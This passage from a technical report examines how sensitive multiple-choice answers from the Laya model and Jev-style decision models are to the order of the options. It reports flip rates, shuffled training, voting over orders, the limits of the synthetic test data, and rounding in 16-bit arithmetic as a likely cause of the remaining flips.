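Once the model could not detect the order, shuffling its training data made no useful difference to stability. Using shared positions alone increased the flip rate.

### Stable answers and correct answers

The three fine-tuned versions of Laya have nearly the same accuracy, although their flip rates range from 11.4% to 0.5%. When an answer stopped changing, it must have settled on a wrong option about as often as on the right one.

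For example, the released model gave a different answer to the Bengali message about a server error in each of the three orders, so it was right once. After shuffled training, it chose "billing" in all three orders, but the correct answer is "technical". On 28 questions in Tamil, the flip rate fell from 89% in the released model to 64% after fixed-order training and 11% after shuffled training. Average accuracy with shuffling was still only 39%, compared with 36% before and 33% for guessing.

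Low confidence was a good predictor of instability. In the released model, 54% of the questions in the lowest confidence group flipped, compared with 16% in the middle group and 8% in the highest. Checking only the lowest group in a second order would cover about 70% of the unstable questions, although one extra order won't expose all of them. Unstable answers also deserve checking because average accuracy was 41.6% on questions that flipped and 78.6% on the rest.

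Voting over the orders improved accuracy much less than training with shuffling. Khan and L added up the model's confidence in each option across all the orders of a question, which took 4.1 runs per question on average. This raised the released model's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7%, or about six questions. The vote can't change the 74% of answers that were the same in every order, and on the others the model was wrong more often than right. The small Qwen decoders discussed earlier gained several times as much from averaging. For the shuffled version of Laya, voting made almost no difference (86.2% against 86.3%).

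### How far the comparison reaches

Qwen3.8-27B wrote both the training examples and the test questions. It received a label, such as "billing", and produced messages to match it. A second call then labelled each message without being given the intended label, and Khan and L discarded the message if the two labels differed. A different model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with 94% to 99% of the final labels, so the labels are probably mostly right. But the filter also removed ambiguous messages, which are the most likely to flip, so real messages of the same kinds could produce more flips than this test did.

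The test questions also use the same options and kinds of message as the training examples. This favours extra training, and its 14.4 points may not carry over to new tasks. Some of the effect seems more general. The developer of Laya also offers a version fine-tuned on a different dataset, which flipped on only 12.5% of the questions, although its accuracy was just 71.0%.

All the fine-tuned versions start from one English checkpoint, and the parallel layout was trained only once. Six orders are a tiny sample of the 479 million possible for twelve options. The released model's flip rate on twelve-option questions rose from 26.7% with six orders to 35.2% with 24, so the headline figures understate how many questions could get a different answer under some order.

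The parallel layout can also reduce accuracy. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, used the same mask and shared positions in Laya but trained only a small adapter, with less than 0.1% of the model's parameter count. Accuracy on ordinary four-option questions fell from 88% to 78%, and three further training runs averaged 74%. Their training questions came from different subject areas than the test questions, unlike Khan and L.'s. Either the small adapter or the unfamiliar subjects could explain the loss.

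### Why the parallel layout does not reach zero

In exact arithmetic, the parallel layout's decisions should never flip. They flipped on five of the 951 questions (0.5%), which Khan and L call essentially zero without looking for a cause.

The detailed results argue against two explanations for the flips. The five questions with flips, two in English and three in the multilingual group, all have three options. An attention window that still followed the real order of the tokens is an unlikely cause, because it should affect long lists most, and the twelve-option questions had no flips in 24 orders. Shortened options are not the cause either. According to *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), Laya limits each option to 48 tokens and starts cutting when the options together exceed 176, but three options can total at most 144.

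Rounding is the most likely explanation. Laya's file stores its weights as 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. If the model also calculates in 16 bits, the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, the standard 16-bit format can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice, one step at a time, therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2,050.

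Blocking attention between options doesn't prevent this. The question and the text still attend to all the options, and the two layers above the encoder combine the option vectors, so the model adds up contributions in the order of the list. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which option is chosen when scores are almost equal. 16-bit scores can also be exactly equal, in which case a program typically returns whichever option comes first.

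Results from other models support this explanation but don't prove it. Set-LLM showed no inconsistencies in 32-bit precision. Amit's models ran in a coarser 16-bit format, and with both changes they still flipped on 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.2% of questions. But Amit's sample input numbers the options, and if those numbers stayed in place when the options were reordered, they would reveal the order.

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports no flips, not counting exact ties, for a decoder in which no token attends to more than one option. Rerunning Laya's five questions in 32-bit precision would be a simple test of the rounding explanation.

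### Jev-style models and language models

Laya has the same kind of interface as Jev, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. TypeSafe markets Jev as a "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. According to *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), Jev can answer with a choice from a list, a level on a scale, or the probability of "yes". In their tests, Jev took 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for GPT-6 Luna. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data.

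In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model designed to choose among given options depends less on their order than one that generates text. In October 2026, they tested two versions of Jev, six language models and twelve open models that imitate Jev's interface. The 1,700 questions came from graduate-level and law exams and had between four and 32 options. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option kept its identifier when it moved. As a control, each model also answered every question eight times in the original order.

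The table shows the two Jev versions and two of the language models. Its last column covers the 487 questions that Jev and all six language models answered correctly in the original order.

| Model | Same answer in eight repeats | Same answer in eight orders | Correct in all eight orders (487 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 84.9% | 59.1% | 85.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 83.6% | 57.7% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.0% | 80.9% | 98.4% |
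| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 35.0% | 69.6% |

Jev's flip rate was 41% to 42% across the eight orders and 15% to 16% across repeats of the same order. Reordering therefore added about 26 percentage points, compared with only 2 to 7 for the language models. GLM-5.3-Flash changed its answers more often than Jev overall, but mostly for reasons unrelated to order.

On the 487 shared questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also kept more correct answers than Jev, at 92.6% to 97.7%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next matched Jev at 84.8%. Song and colleagues conclude that the structured format gives no general protection against order effects.

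The open imitations show this most clearly because their results have almost no random variation. They gave the same answer in all eight repeats to 92–100% of the questions. Yet of the questions they first answered correctly, they got between 23% and 64% wrong in at least one other order. The corresponding figures for Jev were 27% and 28%.

Most of these changes did not show up in Jev's average accuracy, which stayed near 50% and varied by at most 1.5 points between orders. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers, gained 120, and switched from one wrong option to another on a further 176 questions. A plurality vote over the eight orders raised accuracy by only about one point. Even when Jev gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

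The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. Jev answers immediately, while Song and colleagues let the language models reason briefly, which is known to reduce position bias. The language models also scored higher on these questions (56% to 72%), and more accurate models tend to flip less.

Jev's sensitivity to option order depends heavily on question difficulty. On 300 MMLU-Pro questions, where its accuracy was about 86%, reordering the options made 9% to 10% of its initially correct answers wrong, compared with 1% to 3% when the questions were repeated unchanged. Teng and colleagues used different and apparently easier questions, with up to 20 options, and found that one shuffle changed 4.7% of Jev 1.13's answers, while asking the same question again changed 1.3%. On the exam questions, reversing the options once changed 24% of Jev 1.14's answers.

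Teng and colleagues also ran a fairer test of structure by holding the model and training data constant. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on 9,100 decisions. One version was trained on shuffled lists to answer with a letter, and the other was trained to score each option in isolation. Shuffling the options once changed about 7% of the letter version's answers and none of the isolated version's. Accuracy was similar, at 77.9% for the letter version and 78.0% for the isolated version with Qwen, and 80.4% and 79.5% with Gemma. Training the letter version for three epochs instead of one lowered the share of changed answers only to about 6%.
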